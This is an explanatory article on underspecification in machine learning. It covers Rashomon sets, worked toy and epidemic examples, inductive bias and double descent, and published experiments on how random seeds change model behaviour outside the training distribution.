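# Underspecification in large machine-learning models: why training data leaves behaviour outside it poorly constrained

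## How a model can fit its data and still be undetermined elsewhere

In machine learning, a training task is underspecified when many different models fit the training data and pass the usual tests equally well, yet act differently on inputs unlike that data. Because the data don't determine which of these models a developer gets, the outcome depends on chance elements of training, a built-in tendency of the learning method, or, later on, a person who picks the inputs. Similarly, in school algebra, one equation in two unknowns has infinitely many solutions, and checking them against that equation can't single one out.

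Here, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cat". In neural networks, most parameters are called weights. To train a model, developers choose a loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples, and a computer adjusts the parameters to lower the loss by gradient descent. At each step, the computer calculates, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose a little, then adjusts them all slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and a single number, the random seed, fixes both.

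The training examples might be ten years of skin photographs from three clinics, reflecting the cameras, lighting and patients those clinics happened to have. The training distribution is this source, including how often each kind of example appears in it. Since a model with enough parameters can simply store its examples, developers keep some out of training and score the model on those afterwards. This held-out test gives a fair estimate only of the average error on further examples from the same source. It contains almost no out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs of a kind that the training distribution rarely or never produces, such as photographs from a fourth clinic with a different camera.

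### Many models with the same score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave the word "underspecification" its present use. The paper starts with a family of models F, such as all settings of the weights in one network design, and a training distribution P. A model's risk is its expected loss on an example from P. The models whose risk is close to the lowest attainable form the near-optimal set, F*. A pipeline, meaning the whole routine of training and held-out testing, is underspecified if it could return many members of F*. One of these may work as its makers intend in the outside world, but nothing guarantees that the pipeline will return it, because the pipeline checks only the risk on P.

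Breiman (2001) had described such sets two decades earlier. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four people give very different accounts of the same events, and the near-optimal set is therefore also known as the Rashomon set. In his simplest example, an analyst wants the best five of thirty candidate variables for a regression. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within one per cent of the lowest. In the three equations he gives as examples, only one variable appears more than once. He had also trained a small neural network a hundred times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, says he noticed this experiment only after he and his colleagues had finished a far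 larger one on random seeds. He also observes that with very large networks the set of good models has grown as accuracy has risen, although one might expect it to shrink because fewer rules can imitate nature that closely.

Having many different and equally good models is already a problem for a scientist who wants to learn from them. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that nobody can then determine which of them generated the data. In *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026), a deliberate search on the breast-cancer dataset METABRIC found three high-performing models whose important genes did not overlap with those of ten ordinary training runs.

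For someone who only wants correct predictions, having many good models is harmless if they all give the same answers wherever they will be used. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) therefore defines underspecification in terms of disagreement. It considers the largest subset of the model family whose members all have low loss on training and held-out data but disagree with one another on nearly every out-of-distribution input. The degree of underspecification is the share of the family that this subset occupies. Without further assumptions, choosing the model with the best held-out score is therefore not a reliable way to find the one that will do best elsewhere. Underspecification also affects comparisons between methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that in medical imaging, if two runs of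 the same method can differ significantly because of their seeds, a claim that one method beats another needs more evidence than the standard calculation requires.

### Two inputs that always agree

The smallest case fits on half a page. A model has two inputs and two weights, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example the two inputs are equal, and the target equals either of them: (1, 1) should give 1, (2, 2) should give 2, and so on. On an example where both inputs are x, the output is (w₁ + w₂)x, and the squared loss (with the customary factor of one half) is

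½ x² (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

which is zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. These solutions form a line, and that line is the near-optimal set. A held-out test cannot thin it out, because the held-out examples have equal inputs as well and every point on the line scores perfectly. Ten million more examples from the same source would change nothing.

The starting weights determine which point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 gradient descent reaches. The slope of the loss is x²(w₁ + w₂ − 1) with respect to both weights, so each step adds the same amount to both. Their sum moves toward 1 while their difference, w₁ − w₂, stays fixed. Training from (0, 0) keeps the difference at 0 and ends at (0.5, 0.5), while training from (3, −1) keeps it at 4 and ends at (2.5, −1.5). On the input (1, 0), which the training distribution never produces, the first model gives 0.5 and the second gives 2.5. The correct output is 1 if the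 target follows the first input and 0 if it follows the second, so both models are wrong in either case. One additional training example, (1, 0) with its correct target, would have determined both weights.

Suppose someone controls only the second input, while the first stays at 1. The output is then w₁ + w₂x₂. To reduce it from 1 to 0, they must lower the second input to −1 if the model is (0.5, 0.5), but raise it to about 1.67 if the model is (2.5, −1.5). The line also contains (101, −100), where raising the second input to 1.01 is enough, and (1, 0), where the second input has no effect. All four models would have passed the same test. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The model (101, −100) shows how small the alteration can be, because training fixed the sum of the weights but did not limit their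 size.

The same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Fine-tuning starts from the weights that earlier training produced and leaves them unchanged in any direction the new examples do not affect. It can also change the model's answers on inputs that are not among the new examples. For example, if the model with weights (1, 0) is fine-tuned on examples whose two inputs are equal and whose target is twice their shared value, its weights become (1.5, 0.5), and its answer on (0, 1) changes from 0 to 0.5.

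Inputs that nearly always agree are common in practice. In photographs, birds tend to appear in front of foliage and cars in front of buildings, so a classifier can get the label from either the object or the background. Teney and colleagues point out that only a picture such as a bird in a street would distinguish the two. Even the apparently obvious rule of classifying by shape relies on knowledge of the task, since colour or texture may be a better guide for traffic signs or some medical images.

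In medical genetics, a polygenic risk score predicts a trait from a weighted sum over many genetic variants. Many variants occur together so reliably that the data hardly distinguish them, so analysts commonly keep one representative from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues used the UK Biobank, a large British health database, to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of representatives. The scores performed similarly on British participants outside the training set but varied far more on "non-British" participants. A score's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135). The representatives selected by a popular software tool performed slightly better than other selections in the British group, but not in the "non-British" group.

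### An epidemic with two futures

In the examples so far the missing inputs were odd combinations. They can also lie in the future. The SIR model, a standard tool of epidemic forecasting, divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered. The parameter β is the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious:

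dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Early in an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the middle equation is approximately dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I, which gives exponential growth at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from this period determine the growth rate but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1) and β = 0.7 with D = 2 (0.7 − 0.5) both give a rate of 0.2 a day, at which infections double about every three and a half days.

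What happens later depends on R₀ = βD, the number of people whom one infected person infects when everybody is still susceptible. It is 3 for the first pair and 1.4 for the second. Infections stop rising once the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R₀, and dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the infected share at that moment:

1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

For R₀ = 3 this is about 30 per cent, and for R₀ = 1.4 about 4.5 per cent. In a city of a million, about 300,000 people would be infected at once in the first case and 45,000 in the second, even though the early weeks looked almost identical.

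D'Amour and colleagues simulated this forecasting task with data generated exactly from the SIR equations, so a wrong model cannot explain why the forecasts differed. They fitted β and D to the early data by gradient descent, and the starting value of D determined the forecast. The peaks in the two forecasts they compare differ by orders of magnitude. A better fit to the case counts would not help epidemiologists who advise governments, so they bring in other evidence, such as measurements of the virus in patients, which bear on D, and surveys of who meets whom, which bear on β.

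### Why very large models still predict well

This can happen with only two parameters, but large networks have an additional source of freedom because they are often overparameterized, meaning they have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit the training examples exactly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) prove in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples with d input numbers each.

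They also showed that ordinary training finds such fits. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes with 50,000 for training, with a random one and left the training settings unchanged. A network with about 1.65 million parameters learned all the random labels, then got 9.78 per cent of the test images right, which is no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels, without explicit measures against memorizing, the same network also reached 100 per cent in training but got 85.75 per cent of the test images right. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95 per cent of the random labels. Neither the size of a network nor the requirement that it fit the data therefore rules out solutions that fail on new images. A network this large could presumably fit the true training labels along with a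 wrong label for every test image.

Training does not normally return such solutions. The reason must be an inductive bias, which is anything in the architecture or learning method that favours one model that fits the data over another. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts that Tom Mitchell, who formalized the notion in 1980, proved that a learner needs some inductive bias to do better than memorize.

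For linear models, we can calculate the bias. Gradient descent changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so if the weights start at zero, the result is a combination of those inputs. Only one exact fit has that form, the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). In the example above, this is (0.5, 0.5), whose norm is 0.71, compared with 2.92 for (2.5, −1.5). Small weights are reasonable to favour because they limit how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, but a smaller norm does not guarantee better predictions. On handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues obtained a smallest-norm fit with a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2 per cent; when they preprocessed the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6 per cent. In our example, the smallest-norm model answers 0.5 on the input (1, 0), which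 is wrong on either reading of the task.

This bias also explains double descent, a pattern in how held-out error changes as a model gains parameters. The error first falls, because the model captures more of the pattern in the data, and then rises, because it starts to fit noise. Textbooks taught this much, but in 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a second fall at larger sizes, sometimes to below the earlier minimum. They named the phenomenon, although instances in particular models go back to 1989. The error peaks near the size at which the model can only just fit every training example. At that size very few exact fits are available, and the model bends sharply to pass through every noisy point. Beyond it, many exact fits are available. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a larger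 family of models contains all the fits of the smaller one and others, so its smoothest exact fit is at least as smooth. Held-out error therefore improves at the sizes where the data determine the model least.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the puzzlement over how such flexible models generalise was never justified. His favourite example is a polynomial of very high order with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the order of the term. If the data lie on a straight line, countless settings of the coefficients fit them, and the penalty selects the line. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses its higher-order terms to fit the noise as well. Wilson calls this kind of preference, which ranks complicated solutions lower without forbidding them, a soft inductive bias. In neural networks, he attributes much of this bias to the architecture.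 As the number of parameters grows, solutions whose weights can shift without raising the loss much fill a growing share of the parameter space, and these solutions tend to be simple. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew weights at random, without gradient descent, until they found a set with low loss, and the resulting networks performed competitively on new examples.

He backs this with an old theorem. Before seeing the data, give every model h a prior weight P(h), larger for simpler models, with weights that sum to one. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for n training examples and a loss that varies over a range Δ,

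risk of h ≤ training loss of h + Δ √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ]

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, so a huge network whose weights compress into a small file can have a large P(h) and therefore a strong guarantee. For one network with millions of parameters, a bound of this kind limits the error on CIFAR-10 to at most 16.6 per cent, with 95 per cent probability.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that classical theory connects good prediction with the simplicity of a whole class of models, and they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model. A model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The bound above is tight only if the models that fit are simple under the weights P chosen in advance, which is an assumption about the world. Wilson cites evidence that real data do tend to have short descriptions, but this supports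 the assumption without proving it, so the critics seem right on this point.

The outcome of that dispute matters less for behaviour outside the data, because the "risk" in Wilson's inequality is risk on the training distribution. Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero risk, and the inequality does not constrain the model's output for the input (1, 0). An explanation of why large models predict well on new data from the training distribution can therefore be entirely correct without determining how they behave on other data.

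D'Amour and colleagues analyze a network that fits its data but is poorly constrained elsewhere. It has one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are random and fixed. Training sets only the outgoing weights, choosing those with the smallest norm that fit the training data exactly. In the limit of very large networks, two such networks with independent random layers have indistinguishable error on the training distribution, yet the functions they compute differ almost as much as that error allows. For each network, some small constant shift of the inputs roughly triples its error but hardly affects the other's. Choosing the smallest norm led to good performance on the held-out test, but which shift does the harm depends on the random layer, and an adversary who knew that layer could calculate the shift.

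### How little of the input space data can cover

Many language models are not overparameterized, as Wilson remarks, but training still leaves much of their behaviour undetermined, mostly because there are so many possible inputs. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible strings of twenty tokens, the length of a short question. A training text of a hundred trillion tokens contains at most 10¹⁴ of these strings, or about one in every 10⁸⁰.

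Nearly all of those strings are gibberish. But even if only ten continuations are sensible at each position, there are still 10²⁰ sensible strings, a million for every one in the training text. The model produces an output for each of them. Its inductive bias extends what it has learned to a great many of them, since these systems would not be useful otherwise. But the held-out test gives no assurance that this learning extends to any particular unusual string.

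A bigger held-out test would draw on the same source and miss the same strings. Researchers therefore use stress tests, which evaluate a model on inputs chosen to reveal behaviour the held-out test does not measure. D'Amour and colleagues use several designs. One scores subgroups of the data separately, another changes the whole distribution (by adding noise to every image, for example), and a third compares pairs of inputs that differ in a single detail that should not matter.

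### Overfitting, vague questions and structural conflict

A model overfits when it does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples from the same distribution. The network that memorized random labels is the extreme case. A held-out test detects overfitting, but underspecification can remain among models that pass. The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, −1.5) both avoid overfitting, yet their predictions differ by 2 on the input (1, 0).

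"Underspecification" sometimes refers instead to ambiguity in a question, such as "Who won the final?" with no year or sport. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) separates this ambiguity from disagreement between models. Its method adds different clarifications to a question and measures how much the answers vary. The resulting score still identifies ambiguous questions when there is only one model, and so no disagreement between models to measure. This ambiguity comes from the prompt, whereas two models in a near-optimal set can give different answers even to a perfectly clear question.

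Structural conflict is harder to distinguish from underspecification. It is a failure in which the best possible score on the training distribution requires the unwanted behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A doctor's judgement may rest on things the photograph does not show, so the ink carries real information, and a model that ignored it would score worse. But there is no ink yet when the model is supposed to help a doctor reach that judgement. More training on the same kind of photographs would only strengthen the model's reliance on ink. The two-weight example becomes a structural conflict if the inputs are separate noisy measurements of the target instead of copies of each other. The lowest loss then requires some weight on both, training reaches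 the same solution from every starting point, and whoever controls the second input can influence every well-trained model.

To fix a structural conflict, a developer has to give up some of the held-out score, whereas in an underspecified task a model without the fault may score just as well. To distinguish the two problems, D'Amour and colleagues retrain the model with small arbitrary changes and run stress tests on the copies. Under a structural conflict one would expect all copies to show the same defect, so if they fail in different ways, the cause is underspecification. Uniform failures don't establish a structural conflict, however, because a shared inductive bias can also produce them. For example, if every run of the two-weight model starts at (0, 0), every run ends at (0.5, 0.5) and gives the same wrong answer on (1, 0), although another model on the line gets it right. When failures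 are uniform, the only way to identify the cause is to look for a model without the fault that does equally well on the held-out test.

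## Fifty image classifiers that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues retrained image classifiers, medical models and language models, then stress-tested the copies. In their simplest experiment, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fifty times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed.

### The protocol

The copies usually differ in their random seed. The researchers first score every copy on the held-out test. If the scores are nearly equal, the copies all belong to the near-optimal set, and an ordinary evaluation would treat them as interchangeable. The researchers then stress-test the copies, for example on blurred pictures or patients from another clinic, and measure how far their scores spread.

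The spread in stress-test scores counts as evidence of underspecification only if it is large compared with the spread in held-out scores, or with an outside measure such as the gap between competing network designs. The stress-test scores must also be hard to predict from the held-out scores. If the copies with slightly better held-out scores also did best on the stress test, a developer could find them with the ordinary test, and it would have been a mistake to call the weaker copies near-optimal. The researchers check this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

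The differences must also be systematic. Even models that are equally good in general get different images wrong, so their scores vary a little by chance. One way to check for a systematic difference is a permutation test, in which the researchers shuffle the errors among the models at random many times and count how often the shuffled scores spread as widely as the real ones.

This protocol can reveal underspecification but can't rule it out. Training with fifty seeds samples only a small part of the set of near-optimal models. D'Amour and colleagues expect that changing the learning rate, the batch size or the method of drawing starting weights would sample much more of it, so they regard their results as an underestimate of underspecification.

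### What happened on ImageNet

The fifty ResNet-50 models classified 75.9 per cent of the held-out pictures correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. One stress test, ImageNet-C, uses the same pictures with artificial damage such as blur or pixelation. Another, ObjectNet, consists of new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The researchers also ran both tests on a larger network, Big Transfer (BiT), which was pretrained on the huge image collection JFT-300M. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet thirty times from the same checkpoint.

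The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between models in brackets. The damage is at its highest strength.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
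| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated pictures, the ResNet-50 scores spread more than twenty times as widely as on undamaged ones. Chance errors on individual images can't explain this spread. The test has 50,000 pictures, so if errors were independent, the standard deviation at this accuracy would be at most 0.18 points, about a thirteenth of the actual figure. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the fifty models should be about eleven points apart. A model's held-out score did not clearly predict its score on damaged pictures. For every type of damage tested, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation between the two scores included zero, although with only fifty models a modest correlation could have gone unnoticed.

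The ResNet-50 models have nearly the same overall accuracy on ObjectNet, but they often disagree on individual pictures. Two of these models give different answers on 16 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures and on 51 per cent of ObjectNet pictures. Part of the increase arises because ObjectNet is harder, and two models that are both wrong can choose different wrong classes. The models also seem to differ in skill, since random shuffling in the permutation test produced a spread in accuracy as wide as the real one in 0.2 per cent of cases on ObjectNet, compared with 20 per cent on ordinary pictures.

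BiT did better than ResNet-50 on every test, and its copies disagreed at most about half as often, on 6 per cent of ordinary pictures and 25 per cent of ObjectNet pictures. But on pictures with altered contrast, its scores varied more than ResNet-50's, and about twenty times as much as its own scores on unaltered pictures. A BiT model's held-out score gave some indication of its ObjectNet score, with a rank correlation of 0.47. More data and a larger network greatly improved average performance on the stress tests, but an individual model's performance still depended on the seed.

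### Eyes, skin and kidneys

D'Amour and colleagues ran the same experiment on models meant for medical use, including one that detects eye disease caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies of this model with different starting weights and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. The new-camera test had only 287 images against 3,712, which makes its scores noisier, but the difference remained after they allowed for this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras, meaning that a given predicted probability corresponded to nearly the same actual frequency of disease in both, but their calibration differed markedly on the new camera.

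Ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but the evidence is weak. Sampling noise can easily explain the variation for three of the four types examined. The exception is type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its colour and response to sunlight, with p = 0.03. In four independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about one time in nine. D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it would need repeating on a larger set of images before anyone relied on it.

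Their hospital example is stronger because it includes a check on the cause of the failures. The model predicts acute kidney injury from the records of American veterans, and fifteen versions, with five seeds for each of three network designs, had similar held-out scores. The researchers then shifted each patient's record by a fixed number of hours and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. This should hardly affect a model that relies on the patient's physiology, since the hour of a blood test mostly reflects hospital routine. But the scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions in different numbers of cases, and mostly in different cases. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time stamps did equally well on the held-out test. The training data therefore didn't require the models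 to use the time stamps, which points to underspecification rather than structural conflict.

The genetic scores for eye pressure fit the same pattern, although they differed in which variants the analyst chose rather than in a random seed.

### A hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018 and that developers fine-tune for particular tasks. To study seeds at both stages, D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each of the five models twenty times. In one task, the model rates how similar two sentences are. For many professions, they compared how similar it rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking". They then correlated the gap between the two ratings with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 between copies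 that did the task about equally well.

In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the corresponding correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across entirely different types of model, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model. In both tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to reliance on gender, so a model could be accurate without relying on the stereotype.

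The widest spread comes from an experiment on natural language inference, where a model is given two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first. In the usual training set, MNLI, the second sentence tends to follow when the two share most of their words, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. The HANS stress test uses pairs on which this shortcut fails, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI a hundred times for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. The resulting models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on held-out MNLI pairs, but between 0.0 and 66.2 per cent on HANS pairs that swap subject and object.

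Such copies appear to differ in method as well as in score. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the relatively successful ones used the structure of the sentence, while the others treated it much like an unordered bag of words. The paper cites Juneja and colleagues (2022), who found that the two groups occupy separate basins, which are regions of low loss separated by settings with higher loss. In the two-weight example, the perfect solutions formed a continuous line, so a model could move from one to another without its loss rising. Here, the loss of a fine-tuning run that settles in the wrong basin would have to rise before the run could reach the better one. McCoy and colleagues suggest that reducing the variation may require models with stronger inductive biases.

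When D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS test on their hundred copies, the rank correlation between HANS scores and held-out MNLI scores was 0.07. For sentences with spelling errors, the correlation with MNLI scores was about 0.4, so the held-out score does help predict performance on some stress tests. Scores on different stress tests were mostly unrelated, so a developer who picks the copy that does best on one can't expect it to do well on another.

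### Thousands of models on a line

Other researchers have found that the held-out score often predicts performance elsewhere very well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on its own held-out test against its accuracy on a different distribution, using a standard transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a straight line.

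R² measures the strength of such a fit as the share of the variation that the line accounts for. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, R² was 0.997. It was 0.996 for a new version of ImageNet. For satellite images from later years, scored on the region where each model did worst, it was 0.984. Accuracy was usually lower on the new data, but by a predictable amount. Longer training, more data or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. Where this holds, improving the held-out score reliably improves performance on the new data.

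Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical setting in which such a line must appear. Each input is a point in d dimensions with the label +1 or −1. Points labelled +1 form a round, bell-shaped cloud around a centre μ, points labelled −1 form one around −μ, and both have standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ picks the label from the sign of θ·x, and its accuracy is

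Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the new data, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, with Δ an arrow of length one, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Putting these values into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) cos(θ, Δ)

The term with the old accuracy is linear, with the same slope for every classifier. Two classifiers with the same old accuracy can therefore differ in accuracy on the new data only through the cosine of the angle between their weights and Δ. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given weights, with a typical cosine of about 1/√d.

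Suppose that α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and d = 100,000. A classifier with 90 per cent accuracy on the old data then gets about 81.5 per cent on the new, and the random direction typically changes this by only 0.04 percentage points. But if someone who knows the weights chooses Δ to point directly against them, the cosine is −1 and accuracy falls to about 65 per cent. The line therefore requires a shift chosen independently of the particular model, unlike the shift calculated against one random-layer network in the previous section.

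### Lucky seeds

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that much of the variation between seeds arises because test sets are finite. He trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the 10,000 test images. He then split the test images into halves and found that seeds that did well on one half hardly did better than average on the other. The best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other.

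A network's errors on different test images are almost independent. For example, 36.2 per cent of Jordan's networks classified one image correctly and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. Independence would mean that 21.97 per cent got both right, and 21.83 per cent did. Test scores therefore vary by chance even between equally good networks, like the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of differently biased coins. After subtracting this effect, Jordan estimates that true accuracy on the training distribution has a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points across networks. A developer who trained many networks and kept the one with the best test score would gain almost no accuracy on new images from the same source.

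His conclusion covers the total number of errors but not who is affected by them. If the task were medical diagnosis, about one network in three would correctly diagnose a patient corresponding to the first image, even if the networks were equally accurate overall.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues report exceptions to their own rule. The clearest is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to test whether a model can find breast-cancer metastases in images from a hospital it was not trained on. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on the training hospitals were anywhere from about 50 per cent (chance) to 95 per cent accurate on the new one. The spread remained after the researchers averaged each type of model over ten training runs, so random seeds explain only part of it. The fit was also loose, with an R² of 0.54, for models trained from scratch and tested on wildlife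 photographs from new camera locations, although the paper counts this among the linear trends.

Adding random pixel noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also weakens the linear relationship between accuracy on the original pictures and accuracy on the altered ones, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same pattern of variation as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93. The paper's theory predicts this difference. Noise spread evenly across all directions does the most harm to models that rely on directions in which the original pictures varied little, and models with equal held-out scores can differ in how much they rely on those directions.

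*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) shows that in some real datasets, models with higher held-out scores do worse on data from a different distribution. Researchers who select models by held-out score in such cases will discard the ones that do best on that data and never learn that they exist. When better behaviour elsewhere requires lower held-out accuracy, the cause looks more like structural conflict than underspecification.

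Seeds matter much more in the experiments of D'Amour and colleagues than in the others, partly because the experiments cover different ranges of models. Miller and colleagues compare poor classifiers with excellent ones, and over that range the scatter around the line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy on shifted data is comparatively small. Fifty copies of one network have nearly the same held-out accuracy, so scatter accounts for almost all the differences between them on shifted data. Suppose the line has an R² of 0.99 across all models. In a group with the same scatter but a hundredth of the standard deviation in held-out scores, R² would be about 0.01. The held-out score can therefore separate good designs from bad ones and still be useless for choosing between seeds.

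Jordan's own measurements show that the rest of the answer lies in the new data. He trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet a thousand times and estimated the standard deviation of true accuracy on several distributions. It was 0.034 percentage points on ImageNet itself, 0.071 on a recollected version and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. He calculates that the best and worst of fifty runs will differ on the drawings by more than one point on average. He says the reason is unknown, but underspecification is a plausible one, since training on photographs constrains a model's answers on drawings less than its answers on photographs. In both his results and those of D'Amour and colleagues, the seed hardly affects overall accuracy on the training distribution but matters more as the test data move away from it, although how much more varies greatly with the type of change.

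### Starting weights or the order of examples

A seed fixes several random elements, and researchers have disagreed about which of them causes the variation. In the two-weight example, only the starting weights mattered. For real networks, Jordan lists studies that found starting weights more important than the order of the training data, and one that found the opposite. He also reproduced Summers and Dinneen's (2021) finding that changing a single bit in one starting weight causes as much disagreement between runs as changing the seed, although he found that this depends on how long training lasts. If training amplifies any small difference to the same extent, it makes little sense to ask which source matters most.

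Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, compared the effects of starting weights, the order of examples and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with a hundred models for each condition. For models trained on tables of measurements, starting weights mattered most. For instance, when small networks learned to recognize spoken letters in batches of 128 examples, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.8 points with varied starting weights, 0.9 with varied order and 1.1 with varied dropout. Models with different starting weights also disagreed more about individual cases and relied on less similar features.

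The three sources had similar effects in the image experiments, which fits the idea that training amplifies any small difference. Apicella and colleagues caution that they used different networks for tables and images, so either the data or the network could explain the contrast. They also tested the models only on ordinary held-out examples. The BERT experiments give more direct evidence about behaviour outside the training distribution. Copies that shared an original training run tended to resemble one another in how much they relied on gender and in several stress-test scores. Fine-tuning did not erase the resemblance, so a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model inherits the effects of the seed used in the original training run.

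### Averaging the models or adding requirements

Instead of relying on one copy, we can train several and average their predictions. Such a group is called an ensemble. Ensembles are good at flagging unfamiliar inputs, because their members disagree there, but their average can still be wrong. For instance, the two-weight models (0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, −1.5) disagree on the input (1, 0). Their average, (1.5, −0.5), lies on the same line and gives 1.5 on that input, when the right answer is 1 or 0. D'Amour and colleagues point out more generally that averaging good and bad members of the near-optimal set need not do better than carefully choosing one of them.

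Training repeatedly and keeping the best model works only when the test can detect real differences. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT a thousand times each on another language task. True accuracy varied by only 0.21 points across runs of the smaller model, so choosing the run with the highest validation score would mostly have meant choosing a lucky one. It varied by 2.08 points across runs of the larger model, whose fine-tuning is unstable, so keeping the best run makes sense. But this selects for accuracy on the training distribution, so it can't distinguish copies that are equally accurate there.

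To do that, developers need an additional requirement. In a purely underspecified task, the requirement should not reduce held-out accuracy, and the kidney model without time stamps is a small example. Knowing what to require is the hard part, because developers will not remove the time stamps if they have not considered that the model might use them.

### Models made to rely on different features

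The method in *Predicting is not Understanding* addresses this difficulty by producing alternatives for a person to inspect. Teney and colleagues train several models together on the same examples and penalize them for relying on the same features. They measure reliance by the input gradient, a list of how much the output would change if each input number rose slightly. For two models with input gradients g₁ and g₂ at a training example, the penalty is

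(g₁·g₂)² / (‖g₁‖² ‖g₂‖²)

which is the squared cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if both models respond to the same combination of inputs and 0 if the gradients are perpendicular.

Natural pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, so two models could avoid this penalty by differing only in how they respond to patterns that no photograph contains, which would be useless. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that keeps the gradients close to the directions in which natural pictures vary. They learn those directions from unlabelled pictures, ideally of the kind the model will be used on.

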